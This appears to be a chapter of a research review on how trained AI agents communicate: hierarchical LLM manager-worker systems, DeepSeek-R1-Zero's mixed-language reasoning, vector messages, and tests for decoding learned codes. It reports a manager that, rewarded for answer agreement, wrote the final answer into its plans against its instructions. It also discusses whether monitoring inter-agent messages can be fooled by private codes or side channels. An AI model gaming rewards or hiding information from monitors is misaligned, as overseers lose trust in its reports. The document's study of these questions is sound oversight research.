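### Three hierarchies of language models

In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a language model on mathematics problems. One copy, the manager, reads a problem and writes a plan. The other, the worker, reads the problem and the plan and writes a solution. In the main experiments, training alternates between the copies, updating one while the other is frozen.

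Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, built a manager that divides a question into searches and a worker that browses the web and reports back. The two start as copies of the same model but learn separately, with no gradients between them. For each question, the training program runs the whole system eight times and scores each run against the others:

A = (R − mean of R over the eight runs) / standard deviation of R

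This A plays the same role as (R − b) in the four-room game. It multiplies the gradient for every token the manager wrote in that run, whether in a message or in the final answer. If the manager gets the same reward in all eight runs, A is zero and the manager learns nothing from that question.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a much larger system from Moonshot AI. Its manager, the orchestrator, can create workers at any time and assign each one a subtask. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Moonshot reports up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps. The workers are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and only the orchestrator learns.

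| System | Manager's reward | Worker's reward | Which level learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Share of the worker's answers that are correct; −1 for stating a final answer | 1 if correct; −0.5 if wrong; −1 if wrong with no marked answer | Both, in turn |
| Hong and colleagues | 0.9 for a correct answer, 0.1 for format | 0.4 for the manager's correct answer, 0.5 from a judge, 0.1 for format | Both |
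| *Kimi K2.5* | Quality of the result, plus two bonuses that fade to zero | None | Manager only |

None of these rewards depends on the result alone. In the second row, another language model judges how well the worker carried out its subtask. Its grade works much like a subgoal reward and ties the message to its ordinary meaning, since the judge has to interpret the subtask to grade it. Hong and colleagues gave the judge's grade half the weight because a worker may search well even when the manager fails for other reasons. *Cognitive Kernel-Pro* (2025) also combines feedback on subgoals with feedback on the whole task.

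Moonshot's bonuses address two ways delegation can fail. Without them, the orchestrator tended to do all the work alone and send no messages, so the first bonus rewards creating workers. An orchestrator could earn that bonus by creating many workers without dividing the task sensibly, so the second bonus rewards subtasks that workers finish. Both bonuses fade to zero, so the last part of training is close to the outcome-only condition.

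All three systems have a true hierarchy, but none has a narrow channel. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, a plan can be up to 2,048 tokens long, which is about 35,000 bits for a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's.

### Plans that change their function

Wan and colleagues compared their pairs with single models trained on the same problems. Some of these single models wrote their own plan before answering. The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

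| Model | Before training | Trained alone | Trained alone, plan first | Manager and worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.05% | 25.45% | 25.58% | 26.73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.89% | 33.32% | 35.55% | 36.97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.24% | 50.48% | 50.84% | 53.09% |

The pairs score slightly higher, but for Qwen2.5 the whole gain comes from two short tests. The pair solved four more of the 30 problems on one and four more of the 40 on the other. On the remaining five benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 59.5 to 58.8 per cent. A small gain is to be expected, since the worker also receives the problem and the manager can add only advice, not new facts.

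That advice can still matter. In one example, the problem was to count the points with whole-number coordinates strictly inside a rectangle. Without a plan, the model counted the corners twice, so it subtracted 40 boundary points from the total of 99 and got 59. The manager's plan was to find the boundaries, work out which coordinates lie strictly between them and count those. Following it, the worker multiplied 9 by 7 and got the right answer, 63. The plan is written in ordinary English and means what it appears to mean.

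In a second experiment, the manager had to label each message as a decomposition of the problem, a rewritten version of it, or empty. A pair of models with 1 billion parameters each soon settled on the empty message, which is complete pooling. A pair with 8 billion parameters each learned to vary its choice with the difficulty of the problem. Wan and colleagues suggest that the smaller pair sent empty messages to avoid penalties for bad formatting. But they also used software that forces valid formatting, which should have made such penalties rare. Another possible reason is that a weak manager's plans did not help a worker that could already see the problem. Even the larger manager sometimes added little. For one algebra problem, its message told the worker to find the coefficients of a product and then solve for the two unknowns, which is hardly more than the problem implied.

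The clearest change in the messages came from a different reward. Wan and colleagues paid the manager for agreement among the worker's answers, whether or not the answers were correct:

R = occurrences of the most common answer / number of answers

A manager can most easily make a worker repeat itself by telling it the answer. The manager's plans grew into detailed solutions and tended to include the final answer, although the manager's instructions forbade this. The worker began to check the solution it received instead of producing one. Wan and colleagues call this a role reversal. The worker used a stock sentence about going through the solution step by step 30 times as often as under the ordinary reward.

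Every message in this experiment remained readable, but the messages changed from plans to draft answers. Anyone relying on the manager's job description would have misunderstood their purpose, though reading a few messages would have made the change clear. The reward was for agreement between answers, which can all be wrong, so it was not an outcome reward. The experiment shows that reward can change what messages between language models are used for within a single training run, but not that a reward for correct answers would do the same.

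Longer conversations were less stable. In another version, the manager and worker shared one network, took up to 30 turns each and trained without the penalty for diverging from the original model. With suitable settings, accuracy on the training problems rose from about 55 to 70 per cent. With other limits on the length and number of turns, the models filled a turn with repetitions or began to send empty messages after a few turns. The successful runs also lacked the penalty, so its absence alone cannot explain these failures.

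### Instructions to a worker that cannot see the question

Hong and colleagues' worker depends more on its messages, because it receives a subtask and some optional context instead of the full question. They give one example of how training changed such a message. The question was where the fish made popular by the film *Finding Nemo* had been found as a non-native species before 2020, according to the US Geological Survey. Before training, the manager asked for records of the ocellaris clownfish, including zip codes, and the system gave the wrong zip code. After training, the manager asked about the fish from the film that had become invasive after pet owners released it, and the system gave the right zip code.

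Hong and colleagues conclude that the manager had learned to include essential details. But the later message also dropped the name of the species and the request for zip codes, and one pair of messages is not enough to tell which difference mattered or whether the change was typical. The later message is closer to the wording of the original question than the earlier one, so this example gives no sign of a private code.

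In their other example, a puzzle about a Rubik's cube, the manager called the worker twice before training. After training, it called the worker once and relied on a reasoning tool for the rest. Hong and colleagues offer these examples as illustrations and give no counts over many questions.

Hong and colleagues' results also do not show why training both levels worked better on three benchmarks than training only the manager. The worker may have become better at searching, or the two may have adapted to each other's messages. Pairing the worker with a manager from another run (cross-play) would distinguish these explanations, because a worker that had only become better at searching should help that manager too. Hong and colleagues do not report such a test.

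Moonshot froze the workers to simplify credit assignment, which also prevents the manager and workers from inventing a code together. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) also trains only the manager in its main experiments. The manager might still learn odd wordings that happen to work on one frozen model. Moonshot trained its manager with small workers first and larger ones later, which should discourage this because wordings that worked only on the small workers would stop helping.

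With the trained orchestrator, the swarm scored 78.4 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, compared with 60.6 per cent for the same model working alone. On WideSearch, which requires broad searches across many sources, the score rose from 72.7 to 79.0 per cent. It is not known how the orchestrator's instructions to the workers changed during training. *Kimi K2.5* shows how accuracy and the number of parallel workers grew, and includes a word cloud of the workers' roles, but its account of the swarm does not compare early instructions with late ones. Moonshot released the finished model, so others could collect its instructions, but they would also need instructions from before this training to make the comparison. The survey of orchestration traces calls this the best-documented case of a trained orchestrator it found, but notes that the public material is not enough to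 reproduce the training.

### A model that writes to its later self

Reasoning models write a long text before they answer, and each part of the text depends on the parts before it. One can treat this text as a message that the model sends to itself for use in later steps. Such a system has no hierarchy, and each update changes the sender and receiver together because they are the same network. Sharing a network helped the agents in Foerster and colleagues' work find a code, so a private code might form more easily within a reasoning model than between two separate models.

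The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning from a base model with 671 billion parameters, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Fixed rules rewarded correct answers and a format that separates the reasoning from the answer. The reward did not depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and reached 86.7 per cent with majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers.

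The reasoning also became hard to read and mixed several languages within one response. *DeepSeek-R1* traces the mixing to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese. DeepSeek then trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, to correct the problem. Its training began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that some of these examples came from R1-Zero and that human annotators had corrected them. The reinforcement learning that followed included an extra reward for keeping to one language.

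This reward made the text more readable but caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance", in DeepSeek's words as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent, while R1-Zero scored 71.0 per cent, or 86.7 per cent with majority voting. These scores don show how large the degradation was, because the two models differ in their starting examples and later training as well as in the language reward. Measuring the reward's effect would require two runs that differ only in that reward.

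The mixing has at least two possible explanations. It may help the model, for example if some steps are easier to express in Chinese and others in English, in which case the reward for correct answers would favour it. It may also be harmless drift that the reward didn't discourage. The small drop in performance from the language reward fits the first explanation, but it also fits the second, because adding any goal can make a model worse at its main one. To distinguish them, an experimenter could translate R1-Zero's unfinished reasoning into a single language and let the model continue from there. If accuracy fell more than it did after a translation that kept the mixture, the mixture would have been helping the model reach correct answers.

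Under either explanation, the mixture is not a new code, because a reader who knew both languages could look up every word, and the meanings would come from human text. R1-Zero therefore supports only the conclusion that a reward that doesn't depend on readability can make reasoning less readable even when the vocabulary stays human. The model also had plenty of room to write its reasoning, so it gives no evidence about what happens when a model has only a few bits for its notes.

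### Vectors in place of words

Each token that Llama 3 8B writes carries at most 17 bits. The model computes that token from an internal state of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits if each number takes 16. Some recent systems let language models pass such states to each other directly, which in theory lets them send nearly 4,000 times as many bits per step. Much of that capacity is probably unusable, because small differences between states may have no effect on the receiving model.

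Pretraining on human text gives the vectors some meaning from the start, but they lack the constraints that apply to written messages. A vector channel can be differentiable, unlike one that carries sampled words, and a penalty on token probabilities does not directly constrain the vectors. If outcome training distorted these messages, people could not detect the change by reading them.

### A reasoning network with two speeds

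Vectors are also the only messages in the network of Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. It has 27 million parameters and no pretraining on text. Two levels work at different speeds on a puzzle x, such as a Sudoku:

1. The fast level updates its state T times, using the puzzle and the slow level's current state: z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x).
2. The slow level updates once, using the state the fast level has reached: z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L).
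3. After N such cycles, an output layer reads an answer from z_H.
4. The training program compares the answer with the correct solution, adjusts the network, and starts another pass from the states just reached.

After training on about 1,000 examples, the network solved nearly all of a set of very hard Sudokus and found the best routes through 30-by-30 mazes. It scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which a system must infer the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids.

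The network is trained on final answers but not on outcome-only reward. A solved Sudoku gives it the right digit for every cell, whereas a reward of 0 would indicate only that something was wrong. The network also receives this correction after every pass. A reward of 1 or 0 trains only the small component that decides when to stop.

It is doubtful that the slow level learns to instruct the fast one. To save memory, the training program traces errors only through the last update of each level, from the answer to the slow level's final state and from there to the fast level's. It treats all earlier states as constants. The fast level therefore learns what to pass upwards, much as a sender does in DIAL, but the slow level gets no gradient for how its state affected the fast one. Theslow level learns to hold the answer, because the program checks the answer in its state at the end of every pass.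 The message it sends down on the next pass is therefore probably closer to a draft solution than to a plan.

The slow level also has no private information. Only the fast level receives the puzzle directly, and information about it reaches the slow level through the fast level's state. This arrangement is the reverse of the one in the four-room game.

Wang and colleagues argue that the two speeds are essential because an ordinary recurrent network settles too early, after which further steps change little, while each update of the slow level gives the fast level something new to work from. But according to *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), later analyses suggest that the gains may come largely from recurrence (repeated use of the same network) rather than from the hierarchy. The paper also cites the Tiny Recursive Model, in which a single small network, applied repeatedly, matches or exceeds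 more complicated hierarchical designs.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five architectures on grid puzzles. The hierarchical model steadily reduced the number of wrong cells over 16 passes, but so did two transformers that reuse their layers and have no separate fast and slow levels. A plain transformer and a GRU, an older type of network, stayed at more than 30 wrong cells throughout. Steady improvement therefore does not require separate fast and slow levels, although the hierarchy could still affect how fast a network improves or where it stops improving.

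If one repeated network does as well as two levels, a code found between the levels may not be what solves the puzzle. The comparisons do not isolate the effect of the message, because replacing two levels with one also changes the rest of the network. A silence baseline would keep both levels but hide the slow level's state from the fast one during training.

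## Attempts to decode learned messages

A silence baseline shows whether a channel helps, but not what the messages mean. To decode them, an outsider has to connect each message to either the situation in which the sender chose it or the behaviour it causes in the receiver. Either connection can exist without the other, so each needs its own test.

### Informative messages that nobody uses

The mutual information between the situation S and the message M is the number of bits that an observer learns about one from the other:

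I(S; M) = Σ p(s, m) log₂ [p(s, m) / (p(s) p(m))], summed over all situations s and symbols m

If the manager in the four-room game uses a separate symbol for each room, there are four room-symbol pairs, each with probability 1/4. Each pair contributes 1/4 × log₂ 4 = 1/2 bit, for a total of 2 bits, the most that four symbols can carry. If the two southern rooms share a symbol, the total is 1.5 bits.

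Measuring the effect on the receiver takes an intervention. The experimenter holds the situation fixed, gives the receiver each symbol in turn and compares the resulting action probabilities:

C = average over situations o of Σ_m q(m) Σ_a π(a|o, m) log₂ [π(a|o, m) / π̄(a|o)]

Here π(a|o, m) is the probability of action a when the receiver sees o and gets symbol m, q(m) is the weight on symbol m (1/4 for each symbol in this example), and π̄(a|o) is the weighted average of π(a|o, m) over the symbols. If the worker does the same thing whatever symbol it gets, every ratio is 1 and C is zero. If it goes to a different room for each symbol, C is 2 bits.

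| Manager | Worker | I(S; M) | C | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate symbol for each room | Goes to the room the symbol stands for | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Separate symbol for each room | Always goes north-east | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Random symbols | Goes to a different room on each symbol | 0 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Separate symbol for each room | Goes one room too far clockwise | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When the worker always goes north-east, an outsider could read the prize's location from every message, but the messages don't affect what the worker does. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) treats a high causal influence as necessary and sufficient for listening, "and thus communication". But in the case with random symbols, the worker obeys messages that contain no information, so listening is not enough for communication. The success rate is still needed alongside both measures,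 because the clockwise worker gets the maximum score on both and never finds the prize.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed C as "causal influence of communication". Its formula weights each symbol by how likely the sender is to send it in that situation. If a manager always sends the same symbol for the same room, that symbol gets all the weight, and the formula gives zero even for a worker that always follows the manager's symbols. Weighting all symbols equally avoids this problem.

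The situation has to stay fixed because a response can depend on context. In the quarter-turn code, the worker starts facing a random direction, so the symbol and the compass direction of the walk are statistically independent across many rounds. A measure that pools all rounds therefore gives zero, whereas C is 2 bits when the worker's starting direction is held fixed.

A positive C is also easy to get. A worker that goes north-west on symbol 1 and north-east on the other three scores 0.81 bits, even though it treats three of the symbols alike. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls listening in this sense "a relatively weak demand" and adds a stricter version that measures how sensitive the listener is.

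Lowe and colleagues found informative but unused messages in trained networks. Two agents play a game whose payoffs change every round. Both see all the payoffs, send one symbol each in turn, and then act simultaneously. The reward depends only on those actions and the channel carries 2 to 3.3 bits, but the agents are peers whose interests only partly coincide.

The table gives the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). With two possible actions, the maximum is 0.69 nats.

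| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages replaced by random symbols before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The messages predicted the sender's actions just as well when no other agent ever received them. Lowe and colleagues attribute this to the network's design, in which the same internal layer feeds both the action and the message. Training groups situations in that layer by the action they call for, so any output connected to the layer, even an untrained one, partly reflects that grouping. A manager that uses one network to plan and to write messages could likewise appear to communicate when it does not.

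The interventions confirmed that the messages barely affected the agents' actions. The published scores for causal influence start at the logarithm of the number of symbols instead of at zero, so with four symbols the lowest possible score is 1.386. The average was 1.408, and 89 per cent of games were within 2 per cent of the minimum. The messages were largely redundant because the payoffs acted as a side channel that already indicated what the other agent would do. A classifier predicted the other agent's action about as well without the message as with it.

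### Swapping, blanking and retraining

A swap test, which exchanges messages between episodes, measures the loss:

Δ = success with the original messages − success with swapped messages

For a perfect code in the four-room game, Δ is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. It is 0.5 for the partial-pooling code and 0 for the worker that always goes north-east. The worker has received every swapped message before, though it may now receive some in situations where the manager would never have sent them.

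Blanking, which replaces the message with zeros, is less reliable. A blank is not one of the four symbols, so training has not determined how the worker responds to it. If the worker that always goes north-east happens to stop when it gets a blank, its success rate falls from 1/4 to 0, so the messages appear to matter even though it never used them. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend retraining without a channel, as in a silence baseline, instead of removing the channel after training.

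Retraining can also mislead, as an experiment with simulated robot arms shows. In *CoLA* (Kashyap, Zong and colleagues, 2026), arm A picks up a box with a marker in one of three colours and hands it to arm B, which must put it on the tray of the same colour. A's camera always sees the marker, but B's sees it in fewer than 5 per cent of steps. Five times a second, each arm sends 64 real numbers to the other. The arms are peers, their channel is wide, and they learn by imitating a scripted expert without any reward, so the experiment meets none of the three conditions. It is still useful because it combines a probe, a control and a version without messages.

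The arms put the box on the right tray in 76.0 per cent of episodes with messages, but in only 1.3 per cent when every message was zero throughout training. Most of that difference came from failed handovers rather than missing information about colour. The arms trained with blank messages completed the handover in only 8.0 per cent of episodes, while a simpler design with no channel completed it in 88.7 per cent. Kashyap and colleagues acknowledge that the constant zeros impaired the whole policy. A better comparison uses only the episodes in which the box reached a tray. In those episodes, the arms chose the right tray 85.7 per cent of the time with messages and 26.4 per cent of the time in the simpler design. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent.

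Averages over whole episodes can also hide messages that matter only occasionally. Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (*Emergent Language in Open-Ended Environments*, 2024) trained two players on a version of Pong in which they must keep two balls in play without seeing each other. The players are peers, each catch earns a reward, and each message has one to three symbols from an alphabet of three. At every step, the experimenters substituted each possible symbol and recorded the largest change in the receiving player's action probabilities. They then replaced messages with noise only at steps where this change was large, or only where it was small.

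| Messages replaced with noise | Average episode length |
|---|---|
| None | 844 |
| Only where the player was insensitive to them | 803 |
| Only where the player was sensitive to them | 444 |
| All | 460 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the sensitive steps, which occurred in short bursts. Wolff and colleagues conclude that the players used the channel only when they had to coordinate to succeed, even though sending messages carried no penalty.

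Their substitution test measures a message's effect only on the next action, as does the usual form of causal influence. But a manager's message may guide a worker for a hundred steps and may barely affect the next one. The experimenter should instead compare where the worker ends up under each substituted message, which requires simulating a whole episode for each symbol.

### Probes need a control

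A probe can score well on a sender that has learned nothing. Suppose that an untrained manager assigns one of the four symbols to each room at random and then sticks to it. Each symbol has a (3/4)⁴ = 32 per cent chance of going unused, so on average the manager uses 2.73 symbols. The probe can get one room right for each symbol in use, which gives it an average accuracy of 2.73/4 = 68 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The informative quantity is therefore

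gain = accuracy on a trained sender's messages − accuracy on an untrained sender's messages

Kashyap and colleagues have a control in which messages are zero during training. The part of arm A's network that writes the messages therefore receives no gradient and keeps its random starting weights, but a probe can still be applied to the messages it would have sent.

| What the probe predicts | Trained messages | Untrained control |
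|---|---|---|
| Colour, from a single message | 44.2% | 39.7% |
| Colour, majority vote over an episode | 73.3% | 33.3% |
| Height of the box (R², where 1 is perfect) | 0.985 | 0.982 |

Training put information about colour into the messages, but the 40-point gap appears only after a vote over the whole episode. A single message reveals little more about colour than the control does. Arm B chose the right tray more often than the probe identified the right colour, so the messages probably contain colour information that this linear probe does not detect.

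The probe can recover the box's height almost perfectly from both sets of messages. Arm A holds the box firmly, so its own joint angles nearly determine the height, and this information survives random mixing by an untrained network. The probe therefore can't show whether training put the height in the messages or whether B needs it. Removing the messages is more informative. In a plain handover without coloured trays, removing them reduced success from 74.8 to 64.3 per cent when each arm had only its own camera. When the arms shared an overhead camera, success was 90.6 per cent with messages and 88.3 per cent without, a difference within normal variation, because the camera provided a side channel that made the messages redundant.

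Each of these results comes from a single training run. In the coloured-tray task, the same design succeeded 42.0 per cent of the time with 32 numbers per message, but between 73 and 76 per cent of the time with 16, 64 or 128. Message size is unlikely to explain this dip, so chance may have a large effect on the results.

Wolff and colleagues used probes without an untrained control. Their classifier correctly identified which player was higher up from the messages in Pong 68 to 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. The results from the untrained manager show that part of that margin might exist without any learned code. Accuracy rose to between 88 and 93 per cent when the classifier also received one player's observations, but without a classifier trained on the observations alone, it is unclear how much the messages added.

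### Orderly codes and readable codes

Topographic similarity is

ρ = correlation between d(s_i, s_j) and d(m_i, m_j), taken over all pairs of situations i and j

where d counts the differences between two situations or two messages. The table compares the orderly two-digit code for the four rooms with a shuffled version.

| Room | Orderly code | Same code with the southern messages swapped |
|---|---|---|
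| North-east | 00 | 00 |
| North-west | 01 | 01 |
| South-east | 10 | 11 |
| South-west | 11 | 10 |
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 |
| Best success rate | 1 | 1 |

Of the 24 perfect codes, 8 score 1 and 16 score −0.5, so the average is zero. Topographic similarity does not account for the receiver, and in the path-following experiment it fell while the mover was still improving. In *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, Boldt and Mortensen (2024) describe it as a family of measures, because researchers define the distances and the correlation differently. They also cite evidence that such measures miss more sophisticated ways of combining parts and do not track how well a code extends to new objects.

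The swapped code is still quite readable. The first digit shows whether the room is in the north or south, and the second shows which of the two diagonals it is on. An outsider who thinks only in compass directions would miss the second rule.

Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, automate the search for rules of this kind:

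1. The program groups all messages by one property of the situation, such as north or south.
2. Within each group, it looks for positions where every message has the same symbol.
3. If several positions vary together, it treats them as a single pattern.
4. It discards positions that never change in any group.

For the swapped code, the program would find that the first digit is 0 for northern rooms and 1 for southern ones. Grouping the rooms by east and west would reveal nothing, so the program would find the meaning of the second digit only if the analyst had listed "on the same diagonal" as a property. Vanderplaetse and colleagues allow for such derived properties, but people have to think of them.

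In the experiments, a speaker describes an image in a string of symbols and a listener tries to pick it out from a set of candidates. Both receive a reward that depends only on whether the choice is right, as in layered systems trained on outcomes, but the agents are peers. Ten speakers and ten listeners train together. One set of images shows two simple shapes and their relative position, and the other consists of photographs of people, animals and round objects. The ranges cover three ways of processing the images.

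| | Simple shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Listener's accuracy | 24–36% | 94–95% |
| Topographic similarity | 0.13–0.24 | Close to 0 |
| Rules found per speaker | 6–10 | 12–25 |

The program produced a partial dictionary for the shapes. In one code, seven of the ten positions never changed, and the other three indicated features such as whether both shapes were filled in. No pattern indicated where the shapes were relative to each other, which suggests that the listener would confuse images that differ only in that respect.

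The photograph code worked far better but was harder to read. Its rules tended to tie a whole string of symbols to a single value, such as skateboarding, rather than build messages from reusable parts. The two sets of images differ too much for this comparison to show that success makes codes less readable. Speakers may also have described visual features missing from the analysts' list.

The method finds a rule only if a symbol is the same in every message of a group, so one exception removes the rule. For the shapes, Vanderplaetse and colleagues first dropped any message that a speaker used less than 15 per cent of the time for a given combination. This makes the main rules visible but discards rare or unusual messages that an outsider might be looking for. The method also doesn't test the listener, so a rule might describe a regularity that the listener ignores.

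### Translation by belief

An outsider may prefer a translation into ordinary words. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, define the meaning of a message as what a listener who knew the code would believe about the speaker's situation after receiving it. For a message z and a listener who sees x_b, this belief is

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

where x_a is what the speaker sees. The best translation z′ is the human phrase with the smallest value of

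q(z, z′) = average of D_KL(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b)) over the contexts in which the speaker uses z

Suppose a manager sends symbol 3 for both southern rooms. The listener should then believe the prize is in each of them with probability 1/2. "South" produces the same belief, so q is zero. "Somewhere in the building" spreads the belief evenly over four rooms, so q is 1 bit. "South-east" rules out a room that symbol 3 allows, so q is infinite.

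A translation that gives the listener an accurate belief can still lead to the wrong action. In an example by Andreas and colleagues, one language has a separate name for each of three shapes, and the other has only the words "few" and "many" for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever according to the shape's size. For a large hexagon, "many" gives the more accurate belief but leads to the wrong lever, while "few" gives a false belief but leads to the right one. Andreas and colleagues choose accurate beliefs because they want people to understand the system as well as cooperate with it. They also prove that, in an idealised game with one message and rewards between 0 and 1, a translation with q no larger than D reduces reward by at most √(2D), with D in nats. At D = 0.02 the loss is at most 0.2, but from D = 0.5 upwards the bound guarantees nothing.

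They tested the method on a game in which two cars that cannot see each other have to cross an intersection. The cars are peers and exchange 64 real numbers per step, so there is neither a hierarchy nor a narrow channel. The human vocabulary came from about 400 games between people. A simulated human then read a translated message and had to choose which of two situations it came from. It chose correctly 57 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent with random translations. It was right 77 per cent of the time with messages that people had written, and the trained agents were right 85 per cent of the time with their own code. Translation recovered only a small part of what the messages conveyed. It worked better in a game about naming colours, where situations are simpler.

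For a layered learner, the method needs a good model of the situations that arise in the task, and people who have played the manager's part in that task, or at least another source of phrases tied to those situations. Its advantage over a probe is that the analyst doesn't have to guess in advance which fact the message contains.

### Codes from different training runs

In cross-play, if J_ij is the success rate of the sender from run i with the receiver from run j, the gap is

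average of J_ii − average of J_ij over all i ≠ j

If two runs of the four-room game each settle on a random perfect code, a mixed pair agrees on one room out of four on average, so the expected gap in success rate between same-run and mixed pairs is 0.75. An experimenter needs many pairings to estimate this gap because single pairings vary widely. Of the 24 ways the two codes can line up, 9 give no success, 8 give a success rate of 1/4, 6 give 1/2, and 1 gives full success because the codes are the same.

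A large gap may mean that messages from different runs draw different distinctions, not only that they use different labels, as seems to be the case in Chauhan and Bera's driving task. A small gap would show that a decoder made for one run might work on others, but not that people can read the code. Training many senders and receivers together, as Vanderplaetse and colleagues do, forces agreement within the group, but a second group might still arrive at a different code.

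### From messages to signals inside a network

Researchers use similar methods to try to decode the signals that parts of a single neural network pass to one another. A defined channel makes this work easier because the analyst knows where to look, can count the possible messages, and can replace one valid message with another. Inside a network, information may take several routes at once, and a typical signal is a vector of thousands of numbers. Overwriting part of such a vector may create a state that the network never produces in normal use, which raises the same problem as blanking.

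Probing a network's layers has the same main pitfall as decoding messages between agents. In Lowe and colleagues' experiment, the untrained message output was in effect a random read-out of an internal layer, and it correlated with the agent's action although nothing used it. A probe that finds a fact inside a network shows that the fact is available there, but later parts of the network may not rely on it. To show that they do, an experimenter has to change the signal and observe the result.

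A language model's last layer converts an internal state into probabilities for words, and training on human text fixes what those words mean. This gives researchers a starting point for decoding states close to the output. The model may also be able to put some earlier states into words, though its descriptions need testing by intervention. Layered learners trained only on outcomes lack this link to human vocabulary, but correct answers can provide a similar starting point. In the two-speed puzzle network of Wang and colleagues, the slow level's state has to yield the solution at the end of every pass, so part of its meaning is known.

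A final reward of 1 or 0 constrains a message only through its effect on what the worker does. If a message makes the worker go to the north-east room, the analyst can name that effect. A message that modifies a plan over many steps, or works only in combination with the worker's memory, may have no short description.

### Do narrow channels make a system transparent?

The argument for narrow channels as a practical route to transparency is that every message can be tested. With four symbols and 1,000 situations, 4,000 trials show how the worker responds to every message in each situation. This is impossible for a message of 64 numbers, since even if each number had only two values, there would be about 18 billion billion messages. A narrow channel also limits how much a manager can pass on unnoticed, because a single 2-bit message per episode can carry at most 2 bits, whatever the code.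 The partial dictionary for the simple shapes shows that an automatic method can find both what a code conveys and what it leaves out.

But this limit applies to each message, and messages add up over an episode, as in the driving task. If the worker has a memory, the number of situations also grows, because its response may depend on everything it has received so far.

The opposing view is that a readable channel gives false assurance, because the important information may travel elsewhere. In the handover with a shared camera, an outsider could have read the box's position from every message, but the arms would have done just as well without them. The two humanoids carrying a box also coordinated almost perfectly without messages. Someone who monitored only the messages in such systems would get accurate information that had no influence on what the robots did.

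Defenders of narrow channels can reply that these failures are detectable. In both cases, training without messages left success unchanged, which is a reason to look for a side channel. A designer can also close some side channels by restricting what the worker sees. This should be easier in a layered learner than between peers, because a manager that only sends messages makes no movements for the worker to observe. But if both levels see the same screen, as they do in many hierarchies, the worker can get much of the information for itself.

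The reply is weaker when a system uses both routes. If messages carry only half of what matters, a swap test will still show a clear effect, and an analyst may wrongly conclude that the messages explain all of the behaviour. To measure the rest, a study would have to estimate how much of the worker's behaviour the messages account for once its own observations are taken into account. None of these decoding studies reports such an estimate for a manager and a worker.
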